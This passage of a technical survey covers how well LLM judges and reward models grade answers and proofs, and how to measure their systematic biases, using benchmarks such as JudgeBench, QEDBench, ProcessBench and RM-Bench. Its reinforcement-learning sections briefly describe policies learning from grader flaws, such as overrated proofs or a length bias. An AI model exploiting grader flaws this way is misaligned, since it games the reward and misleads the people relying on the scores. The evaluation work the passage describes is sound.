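References are economical when one question has many answers. For PPE's sets of 16 answers, one reference and sixteen calls to Jev cost about half a US cent per question, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Jev selected a correct answer on 90.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 on 91.2%.

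Rubrics can convey a solution in the same way. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the trained Tulu3 judge rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B, its JudgeBench score rose from 35.8% to 59.2%. The larger model saw both answers when it wrote the rubrics, so they could indirectly reveal which answer it judged correct. Rubrics that the small judges wrote for themselves made little difference on average, but on selected RM-Bench pairs, rubrics that GPT-5 rated as poor lowered the Qwen3 judge's score from 61% to 49%.

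### Repeated judgements

Averaging several judgements reduces errors that vary from run to run. If a judge has a 71.6% chance of ranking any given pair correctly, independently on each attempt, a majority of five verdicts is right about 86% of the time. If the judge always gets the same 71.6% of pairs right, the majority is still right only 71.6% of the time.

Liu and Wang measured a gain close to the first case. A version of ReVeR scored 71.6% on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs with one judgement per answer and 87.2% with the average of five. On the knowledge pairs, its score rose from 59.3% to 65.9%. Some of the gain comes from breaking ties, which Liu and Wang count as errors. ReVeR gives most of its points for yes-or-no rules, so two answers can easily get the same score from single judgements, but averages of five seldom tie. On RewardBench 2's precise instructions, averaging added only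 2.3 points, so the judge mostly repeats its mistakes there.

Wang and colleagues report a related effect for DRM-Multi-8B, a reward model that draws its scores at random from a learned distribution. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.5% with one draw per answer to 65.6% with 32. The extra draws mainly remove noise from the random sampling. An ordinary scalar reward model returns the same score every time, so repeated scoring doesn't help.

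### Tools

A tool seems likely to help most with precise instructions, since a program can count words or letters exactly. In an example from Liu and Wang, the response must contain the letter p at least 15 times, and one answer has 16 while the other has 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM, a judge that reads the answers but runs no code, both wrote the correct rule. Across three repeats with the answers in both orders, ReVeR counted the letters with a line of Python and chose the right answer every time, while Rubric-ARM always chose the wrong one.

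ReVeR's best version scored 55.0% on the precise-instruction questions of RewardBench 2, compared with 41.9% for the best of the other reward models in the same comparison. A Skywork reward model scored higher in the published results, at 66.3%, without running any code. The untrained base model scored 27.7%, close to guessing, with the same Python interpreter and instructions as ReVeR, so the judge has to learn when to run code and how to use the output. Liu and Wang did not report the trained judge's score without its interpreter, which would have isolated the tool's contribution.

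Results on JudgeBench are similarly mixed. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, TIR-Judge scores 71.8% on maths, 70.7% on coding and 66.7% overall. VerifiAgent, which also checks answers with tools, scores 45.5% overall when built on Qwen3-8B. Both graders score far below the large reasoning models in Subramanian's tests.

### Whether judging is easier than solving

People often assume that checking a solution takes less ability than finding one. To see what accuracy to expect from a judge with no special skill at checking, suppose it solves a share s of the questions itself and picks whichever answer matches its own. It is right on every question it solves. On the rest, its wrong answer either matches the wrong solution in the pair, so it picks that one, or matches neither, so it guesses. Its accuracy therefore lies between s and (1 + s)/2.

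In the JudgeBench tests by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems, so this method would judge between 55% and 77.5% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65%, which would give between 65% and 82.5%. The models judged 57% and 64% of the pairs correctly, close to the method's minimum for each. The test was hard for GPT-4o because it wrote the wrong solutions and is likely to repeat them. GPT-4o judged maths pairs better than it solved maths problems, but it judged coding pairs worse than it solved coding problems, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes them harder to match.

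The later experiments also suggest that much of what makes judging hard is having to solve the problem. Jev falls behind GPT-6 mainly on tasks where the judge has to work out the verdict. Li and colleagues found it within about two points of GPT-6 on factual answers that came with supporting evidence, and within three when checking a final answer against a reference. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles. Wrong labels don't explain the gap. People who didn't know which judge had given which verdict reviewed 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

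General ability also predicts judging ability. Across 12 decision models, Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 between judging accuracy and the score on a general leaderboard that contains no judging tasks. The correlation falls to 0.89 without the Kev models, and it is only approximate because there are so few models.

Judging an answer is easier than solving the question when the judge can compare the answer with something, such as a reference, a source document or the output of a program. Without that, a judge is likely to be weak on questions it can't solve, so an evaluator should measure how often the judge solves the same questions.

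### Ceilings and familiar training data

The original RewardBench no longer separates strong graders. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 95.5% on it. Scores on its reasoning part, which covers maths and code, are also a poor guide to scores on harder tests. Chen and colleagues report that ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model from 2024, scores 97.3% on that part, but Wang and colleagues report that it scores 53.2% on JudgeBench, barely above chance.

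The best judges are close to the highest achievable score on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 5.5 misses about 19 of the 350 pairs, and some of those probably have wrong labels. RewardBench 2 appears to leave more room for improvement, but wrong labels may account for some of it. Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the audited precise-instruction labels as suspect, and if all of those were wrong, a perfect grader would score only 79% in that domain. The pairwise version of PPE is furthest from 100%, with a best score of 75.1% in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. In some of its pairs, both answers may be guesses that happened to be right or wrong, which would lower the highest achievable score there too.

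Training on data similar to the test can raise scores even if no test questions leak. Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and Wang all trained their graders partly on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences. The first two groups also used the same kinds of public maths and code pairs. Liu and Wang included instructions modelled on IFEval, and their judge has its clearest lead on instruction following. That lead may reflect a real skill, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge handles kinds of constraints that were missing from its training data.

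The Skywork reward models' results are the hardest to interpret. Land and Bikel found that one second-generation model agreed with suspect RewardBench 2 labels far more often than comparable models did. Another model from that generation, shown in the table above, beats the older Skywork model of the same size by 6 points on RewardBench 2, 10 on JudgeBench and 14 on PPE correctness. Memorising RewardBench 2 alone would not produce the gains on the other two test sets. But training on similar questions or on the same labelling habits could raise all three scores, and the newer and older models also start from different language models. It is therefore unclear from these scores how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions.

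## How well graders judge proofs and reasoning steps

In a proof problem, the conclusion is given, so a grader has to judge whether the steps establish it rather than check a final answer. Even when a problem has a short answer, a solution can reach the correct answer through an invalid argument.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer with an incomplete proof. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found that b = 0 and that a is 5 or −4, rejected −4 because g would decrease, and concluded that g(x) = 5x is the only solution. But o3 never ruled out functions of any other form. A check of the final answer would accept this solution, but competition graders would give it few marks or none.

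Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Grok 4 answered 73.1% of the short-answer problems correctly but earned only 18.6% of the marks on the advanced proof problems. The two sets contain different problems, so some of that gap reflects differences in difficulty.

As an automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also much less reliable at judging whole proofs than at checking final answers. When Luong and colleagues prompted it to compare final answers with a reference, it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions.

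### How experts mark proofs

Olympiads mark each proof from 0 to 7. In IMO-Bench's guidelines, 7 means complete and rigorous, 6 means almost correct with minor errors, 1 means some relevant progress, and 0 means no useful progress. Experts may also give marks in between. Most olympiad proofs get 0 to 2 or 5 to 7, because a contestant has usually either found the main idea or missed it.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard to aim for as a rubric, several graders and a way of reconciling their marks. The rubric, or marking scheme, lists the results that earn points on a particular problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues argue that without a clear scheme, graders award partial credit subjectively and inconsistently. When they collected expert marks for 435 proofs by language models, they had a model draft each scheme and experts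 verify it.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, followed this procedure on a large scale. They recruited 48 experts and gave each one problems from the fields they publish in. The expert assigned a mark, justified it, and marked where each error occurred in the text. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers told graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference.

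Even experts disagree about individual marks. Ospanov and colleagues had two people grade 48 olympiad proofs, and their marks were identical for 58% of the proofs, within one point for 85% and within two points for 94%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This statistic weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. An evaluator should report these figures both for agreement between experts and for agreement between the automatic grader and an expert, since a grader that matches an expert's exact mark 58% of the time is doing about as well as a second expert.

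### Accurate averages and wrong marks

IMO-Bench's proof grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, a reference proof, the marking guidelines and the proof to grade. Luong and colleagues ran it on proofs by 14 public models, which each attempted 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation between the models' average automatic marks and their average expert marks was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. The correlation was 0.87 for 170 internal models on the advanced problems.

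These are correlations between averages, and averaging over 30 problems removes much of the error in single marks. Suppose each automatic mark differs from the expert's by an independent random error with standard deviation s. The error in a model's average is then s/√30, or about 0.18s. The public models' expert averages on the advanced problems have a standard deviation of about 0.70 marks, so the expected correlation is

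r = 0.70 / √(0.70² + s²/30).

If r is 0.93, s is about 1.5 marks. A grader would have errors of about this size if it gave 7 instead of 0 to one proof in twenty and marked the rest perfectly. It would then make 21 serious mistakes on the 420 advanced proofs, but the averages would still correlate at 0.93.

The grader may have marked the internal models' proofs as accurately as the other proofs, despite the lower correlation. Versions of one system under development may have similar scores, and a narrower spread of scores lowers the correlation even when the grading errors stay the same size. But a developer comparing such versions needs to detect small differences, so 0.87 may be the more relevant figure.

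Luong and colleagues also tabulated the expert and automatic marks for all 840 proofs in a confusion matrix, which counts how often each expert category received each automatic one. The most common confusion was between Incorrect (0 points) and Partial (1 point). One such mistake changes a model's average over 30 problems by 0.5 percentage points. Giving 7 points to a proof that deserves 0 changes it by 3.3 percentage points, which is still small compared with the 10- or 20-point differences between many of the models.

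A constant shift in marks also leaves the correlation unchanged. If a grader gave every proof one mark more than the experts did, its averages would still correlate perfectly with theirs. Luong and colleagues report that their grader tends to mark too generously.

They describe two individual marks that were seriously wrong. One was for a proof about four positive numbers that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The proof combines this condition with the true inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4) to conclude that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because both premises only put lower limits on the sum and don't show which limit is larger. The numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 are a counterexample. Their sum is 14 and their product is 20, so the condition holds (28 ≥ 20), but the conclusion would require 16.9 ≥ 20. An expert gave the proof 0, while the automatic grader repeated the faulty step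 and called it correct.

In the other error, the automatic grader was too strict. A geometry proof used an approach that the marking guidelines did not cover, and one of its lemmas left out a necessary condition. The automatic grader gave the proof 0 because the lemma is false as written. The expert gave it 6 because the lemma follows immediately once the condition is added, and the rest of the proof is sound.

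Luong and colleagues therefore used expert marks for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend using the automatic grader alongside human checks wherever individual marks matter. They matter in reinforcement learning because each proof's mark determines its reward. If a policy writes eight worthless proofs and the grader gives one 7 and the rest 0, GRPO with division by the standard deviation assigns the overrated proof an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The update makes the overrated proof more probable, even if the grader's average marks are accurate.

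IMO-GradingBench, another part of the collection, measures the accuracy of individual marks. It contains 1,000 expert-marked proofs, divided roughly equally among four categories, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Graders get only the problem and the proof. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, with 54.0% of proofs categorized correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the grader with the 0.93 correlation, managed 44.3%, with an average error of about 2.1 marks out of 7. The 0.93 correlation was for marks averaged over 30 problems, and that grader also had a reference proof and guidelines.

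### University-level proofs

QEDBench, by Gonzalez and colleagues, tests judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, in ten fields from analysis to graph theory. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Seven judges marked the proofs on the experts' scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table converts three judges' published rates to counts per 1,000 proofs. The experts would pass 677 of these and fail 323.

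| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed share of passed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 (38.0%) | 59 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 (39.6%) | 83 (12.3%) | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 (74.8%) | 17 | 27% |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as closest to the experts in overall strictness, because its pass rate is only 4.5 points above theirs. But per 1,000 proofs, it accepts 128 flawed ones and rejects 83 sound ones, and the wrong rejections offset most of the wrong acceptances in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is further from the experts', but it makes fewer errors, 182 per 1,000 proofs compared with DeepSeek-V3's 211. An evaluator should therefore report the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, since large numbers of both errors can cancel out in a pass rate.

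Judges are too lenient in some fields and too strict in others. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept familiar steps in a standard contour integral without a written derivation, while some judges deduct marks when the derivation is missing. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly too strict on algorithms.

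Some of the false positives are small disagreements about how serious an error is. A proof with an expert mark of 0.75 fails, so a judge that gives it 0.9 produces a false positive even though the two marks differ by only one level. These cases were common in analysis, where a proof might confuse two kinds of convergence but otherwise be sound. But the cut-off doesn't fully explain the leniency, because the same pattern appeared when Gonzalez and colleagues asked the judges for a plain pass or fail.

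They also gave the judges two versions of the rubric. The expert version allows steps that a specialist would consider obvious, while the course version penalises a proof for using an advanced theorem without deriving it. Switching from the expert rubric to the course rubric barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts, with the correlation falling from 0.69 to 0.67 and the average error rising from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions won't fix the judges. However, the experts marked only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have agreed with them less. The result shows that this judge is hard to make stricter through instructions, but it doesn't show that rubrics are of little use.

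### What reference proofs and rubrics add

In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) compared grading with and without this extra material. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of proofs written by language models. The first has 385 attempts at problems from the 2025 IMO and US olympiad, with marks from the MathArena project. The researchers removed most of the attempts marked zero to balance this set. The second has 90 proofs for problems from the IMO shortlists, which they marked themselves.

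Their full procedure has five steps:

1. Group the known solutions to a problem by approach.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide the seven points among those steps to make a rubric.
5. Look for errors in the proof, compare it with the reference and assign marks from the rubric.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 depend only on the problem, so a developer can run them once per problem and reuse the results for every new proof. A shorter version finds a matching reference but builds no rubric.

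| Material given to the grader | MathArena: kappa | MathArena: average error | Shortlist: kappa | Shortlist: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| Plus a similar reference proof | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| Plus a rubric made from the reference | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

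Milestones are intermediate results that a proof can reach by any route. On the MathArena proofs, the reference alone reduced the average error by only 0.05 marks out of 7, and the rubric accounted for most of the improvement. Averaging several marks from the simple grader brought no consistent benefit on the shortlist proofs, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

Without a reference, the grader was too lenient with weak and incomplete proofs, which experts had marked from 0 to 4. It almost never gave a mark below 3, even to proofs that deserved 0. As a result, only 32% of its MathArena marks were within one point of the experts' marks, compared with 56% for always giving the most common mark. The grader was much more accurate on proofs that deserved 5 or more, so it could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well.

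This seems to conflict with QEDBench, where even the best judge passed 38% of flawed proofs. The results probably differ because Mahdavi and colleagues' proofs mostly either made little progress or were complete, while QEDBench includes many that are nearly right. A false-positive rate depends on how plausible the wrong proofs are, so a rate measured on one set can't be assumed to hold for another.

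To test subtle flaws, Ospanov and colleagues took correct proofs of the six problems in the 2025 US olympiad, chose a target mark at random and inserted errors that should cost the corresponding number of points. This produced only 48 proofs, and inserted errors may differ from natural ones, but the researchers know where each error is and why it matters.

When given a reference proof and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached a kappa of 0.70 with the experts, compared with 0.76 between the experts themselves. Without this material, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts without the material, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference proof.

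Ospanov and colleagues report whether four judges marked too leniently or too strictly when given the reference and marking scheme. Kimi-K2.5 was too lenient by an average of 2.2 marks, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by 0.7. The direction can also change with the prompt. On machine-made faulty proofs, with its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5-27B marked 1.5 points too high with a reference but 3.4 points too low without one. Evaluators should therefore measure leniency with the exact prompt they will use.

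Taking the most common of 16 marks (majority voting) helped slightly, mainly by making the results more stable. Using a reward model to choose among the 16 gradings was no better than majority voting. For all four judges, agreement was lower with either of the two reward models that score a whole answer than with majority voting.

The paper's own method, MABGrader, did better. It has the judge write a case for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly asks the same judge how fair each case is, asking more often about the promising marks. Compared with a majority vote using the same number of samples, it raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its average leniency from 1.4 marks to 0.3. But it changed Qwen3.5-27B from 1.8 marks too lenient to 1.0 too strict, so bias still needs to be measured.

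Reference proofs are much more useful here than short reference answers because they show which ideas are necessary. They can also lead graders to penalise original proofs, such as the geometry proof that IMO-Bench's grader rejected. Comparing a proof with the closest of several references reduces that risk, as does giving points for milestones. Neither method helps with a new theorem, which has no reference proof.

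### Finding the first wrong step

A mark for the whole proof doesn't show where the argument failed. ProcessBench, a test set that Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, measures whether a grader can find the first wrong step. It has 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions, and experts labelled each one with the number of that step, or with −1 if every step is correct. The labels stop at the first error because people may reasonably disagree about whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a false one.

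A judge reads the solution and names a step or returns −1. For a process reward model, the prediction is the first step that scores below a threshold chosen on separate data.

ProcessBench reports an F1 score that combines two accuracies. One, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which the grader names exactly the right step. The other, b, is the share of correct solutions for which it reports no error. F1 is their harmonic mean:

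F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Suppose a judge examines 100 flawed solutions and 100 correct ones. It reports an error in 80 of the flawed solutions but identifies the right step in only 60, and it clears 90 of the correct ones. Then a = 0.6, b = 0.9 and F1 = 0.72. The 20 solutions in which it reported an error at the wrong step count as failures. A judge that always reports no error would have a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 would be 0, although the ordinary average of a and b would be 0.5. The name F1 can mislead because it usually refers to a combination of precision and recall.

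In the original tests, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9% over the four sources of problems, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on school-level word problems but only 53.5% on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Both models are now old, so these figures are only a baseline for newer graders. The gap between the two models suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps graders locate errors as well as rank solutions. An evaluator should also report a and b separately, since a grader that misses errors can have the same F1 as one that flags correct steps.

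### One missing case under three kinds of label

Omissions are hard to locate because every line on the page may be true. Suppose the task is to prove that a square number never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and a solution has these steps:

1. If n = 3k, then n² = 9k², which leaves remainder 0.
2. If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
3. Therefore n² never leaves remainder 2.

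The proof leaves out the case n = 3k + 2. The conclusion is still true, because (3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. A grader that only checks whether each statement is true will find no error. To detect the gap, it has to check whether the two cases cover every integer.

| Test | Result for a good grader | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof mark | A mark below 7 | Where the gap is |
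| First-error label | Step 3, the first step that doesn't follow | How serious the gap is, and whether later steps contain other errors |
| Pairwise ranking | A lower score than a complete proof | Whether the grader would accept the incomplete proof on its own |

The right mark for a proof with a missing case depends on the rubric. One expert might give it 6 because the missing case is as easy as the others, while another might give much less because a third of the argument is absent. A marking scheme settles this by stating the deduction for each missing case. If the evaluator then converts marks to pass or fail with a lenient cut-off, the proof may pass, and the results won't show that a case was missing.

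Annotators also need a rule for labeling the first error when a proof omits a case. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, so the error belongs to step 3, which draws a conclusion about all integers from two cases. But an annotator could instead mark the point after step 2, where the missing case should have been. The guidelines should define the first error as the first step that relies on the omitted part. For a process reward model, it also matters how the step scores are combined. With scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30, the minimum is 0.30, which reveals the gap, while the mean is 0.75 and may still pass the threshold.

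In a pairwise test, a grader can rank the complete proof higher just because it is one case longer. The evaluator can remove that clue by adding a redundant third case to the incomplete proof: if n = 3k + 3, then n² = 9(k + 1)², which leaves remainder 0. This case is true but repeats the first one, since 3k + 3 is also a multiple of 3. Both proofs now have three cases and nearly the same length, but only the complete proof covers every integer.

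## Finding systematic disagreements with human judges

If a grader ranks one proof above another because it is longer, it will probably make a similar mistake whenever the worse answer is the longer one. This error is systematic because it depends on a feature of the answers other than their correctness. Scattered errors, which depend on no such feature, add noise to training but push the policy in different directions and tend to cancel out. A bias towards length pushes the same way on every question, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

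Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a grader's errors depend on a feature such as answer length. Suppose one grader ranks 75% of pairs correctly regardless of length, while another ranks 88% correctly when the wrong answer is shorter and 62% when it is longer. Both graders score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair.

Bias may explain only part of the drop from 88% to 62%. Long wrong answers may also be more convincing, in which case careful people would make more mistakes on them too. Human verdicts on the same pairs give an estimate of how much harder those pairs are.

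### Comparing the grader, a person and the truth

The comparison uses the grader's verdict on each pair, the verdict of a person who hasn't seen the label, and the label itself, which marks the correct answer. The label has to come from a separate source, such as a reference answer or a set of tests, because a person who supplied both the label and the verdict would appear never to be wrong. The invented example below has 400 pairs, and the wrong answer is longer in half of them.

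| | Wrong answer shorter | Wrong answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 152 | 108 |
| Only the grader wrong | 16 | 52 |
| Only the person wrong | 24 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Grader's accuracy | 88% | 62% |
| Person's accuracy | 84% | 80% |

The grader's accuracy falls by 26 points and the person's by 4, so the grader's drop is 22 points larger. With 200 pairs in each group, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±10 points. The estimate is based on the assumption that harder pairs would lower both accuracies equally. If some of the person's drop comes from a bias towards length rather than from difficulty, 22 points understates the grader's bias.

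The errors that only the grader makes are the best place to look for an unknown bias. They rise from 16 to 52 when the wrong answer is longer, and someone reading them would soon notice that most of the wrong answers are long. Errors that only the person makes may show where the grader is more reliable than people. Shared errors are harder to interpret, because the pair may be difficult, the label may be wrong, or the grader and the person may have the same bias. When the wrong answer is longer, the grader makes 76 errors in 200 pairs and the person makes 40. If these errors were independent, about 15 would be shared (76 × 40 / 200), but 24 are.

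### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who pick answers at random agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge picks the first or second answer. This is the unweighted version of the statistic used earlier for proof marks. If the answers appear in random order and each judge picks the first one half the time, p_e is 0.5.

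Suppose a second person judges the same 400 pairs. The last column is invented, while the middle one follows from the counts above.

| Pairs | Grader and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer shorter | 80% agreement, κ = 0.60 | 79% agreement, κ = 0.58 |
| Wrong answer longer | 66% agreement, κ = 0.32 | 77% agreement, κ = 0.54 |
| All | 73% agreement, κ = 0.46 | 78% agreement, κ = 0.56 |

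When the wrong answer is shorter than the correct one, the grader agrees with a person about as often as a second person does, but when it is longer, the grader agrees much less often. From the overall kappa of 0.46 alone, a reader would conclude only that the grader is somewhat worse than a second person.

Kappa also depends on how the evaluator records the verdicts. Recording each one as "picked the correct answer" or "picked the wrong answer" raises chance agreement to 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66 and lowers the overall kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. The higher value measures how often the two pick the same answer, and the lower one measures whether they make mistakes on the same pairs. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

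A grader that agrees more with people isn't necessarily more accurate. If a person is right on 82% of pairs, a perfect grader would agree with them on only those pairs, for a kappa of 0.64, while a grader that copied all of their mistakes would have a kappa of 1.

### Two tests for a suspected bias

The most direct test changes one feature of an answer and leaves its content alone. To test for length bias, for example, the evaluator rewrites the correct solution at three times the length, checks that it is still correct, and measures how often the grader scores each version above the same wrong solution. Any difference comes from the length or from a side effect of rewriting. Testing a paraphrase of the original length helps to separate the two, because any change in accuracy it produces can't come from length. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to measure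 what reward models respond to. It compares rewrites that change different attributes, and treats whatever all the rewrites have in common as an artefact of rewriting.

The alternative is to estimate the effect from unedited answers with a regression that controls for correctness. For a pair of answers A and B, a simple version is

log-odds that the grader picks A = a·c + b·l,

where c is +1 if A is correct and −1 if B is, and l is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The coefficient a is the weight on correctness and b is the weight on length. In the example, the grader's accuracy of 88% when the correct answer is longer gives a + b = 1.99, and its accuracy of 62% when the correct answer is shorter gives a − b = 0.49. So a is 1.24 and b is 0.75. The same calculation for the person gives 1.52 and 0.14. According to this model, the grader would pick the longer of two equally correct answers 68%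 of the time and the person 53% of the time.

The evaluator can add terms to the regression for formatting, tone and other features, which matters when long answers also tend to have more headings. But this controls only for features the evaluator has measured. If longer answers are also more complete, and the label records only the final result, the length coefficient will include a reasonable preference for complete answers. When the evaluator tests many features at the usual 5% level, about one in twenty of those with no real effect will still look like a bias, so any finding should be confirmed on new questions.

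### How RM-Bench varies style

RM-Bench is built around the first kind of test. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of correct and wrong answers in four domains. The benchmark has 529 maths questions, 441 on safety and 228 on code. The paper gives both 129 and 183 as the number of chat questions. GPT-4o wrote both answers to each question, except that another model wrote the unsafe answers to harmful requests. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used reference answers or unit tests to find a correct one and a wrong one. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into an answer, and annotators checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong.

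Every answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. The nine resulting pairs fall into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
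| Correct: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct: detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a preference for elaborate style helps the grader there and hurts it on the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The two answers in a Normal pair match in style but can differ in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a grader that favours length has a small disadvantage on Normal pairs too.

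The table shows four of the reward models from the 2024 results. The last column is the weight on style divided by the weight on correctness, calculated from the Easy and Hard scores as in the regression above. This ratio is approximate because the scores are averages over four domains.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 1.1 |
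| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 0.7 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 1.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −0.5 |

The often-quoted figure of 46.6% is the Hard score of the model with the best average. It is below the 50% expected from guessing, and the model scored only 28.4% on Hard maths pairs and 30.7% on Hard code pairs. Nemotron had nearly the same average but scored almost 10 points higher on the Hard pairs. SOLAR scored highest on the Hard pairs and lowest on the Easy ones, so it seems to favour plain answers. A high Hard score can therefore reflect this bias, and an evaluator should read it together with the Easy score.

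Some of the low Hard scores probably come from wrong labels, since the Hard chat pairs had the highest share of suspect labels in Land and Bikel's audit. RM-Bench also has no human verdicts on its pairs, so it shows how much style leads a reward model to disagree with the labels, but not whether style would affect people any less.

### Scores from late 2026

Style still has a large effect on some reward models. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference set. It scored 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, much like the models of 2024. In the same month, Liu, Miao and colleagues reported Hard accuracies from 44.6% to 60.0% for five reward models.

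The two sets of results don't seem to use the same scoring, so the 60.0% is not clear evidence of progress. On Hard pairs, InternLM2-7B scores 58.3% in the 2026 paper but 45.1% in the original one, and RM-Mistral-7B scores 44.6% and 34.9%. Averaging over the domains differently could explain part of these differences.

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an overall score of 76.1% for RIGHTDIFF, their eight-billion-parameter judge, which lists the differences between two answers before choosing one. It scored 92.4% on safety, 75.9% on maths, 73.1% on chat and 63.2% on code. The comparison doesn't include the second-generation Skywork reward models, so 76.1% may not be the best score available. The paper gives no separate score for the Hard pairs. An average of 76% could come from 76% on all three levels or from 95%, 80% and 53%, and only the first would mean style has no effect.

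The 2026 results also include a comparison with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs of answers in which the voter chose the shorter one. Four of their five reward models preferred the voter's choice in only 20% to 36% of these pairs, and the fifth, InternLM2-7B, did so in 51%. These figures exaggerate the disagreement with people in general, because the researchers selected each pair by one person's vote, and a second person would probably disagree with some of those votes. If two people agreed on 70% of the pairs, a reward model as good as a person would score 70%.

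### How large the other biases are

The widest set of controlled tests comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026), which tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Four were recent models, of which three were second-generation Skywork models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and one was by that benchmark's developers. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

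| Feature | Test | Four recent models | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is much longer | −7.5 to −25.0 points | +34.2 points |
| Hedging | Change in accuracy when the correct answer expresses doubt | −22.6 to −30.6 points | −9.4 points |
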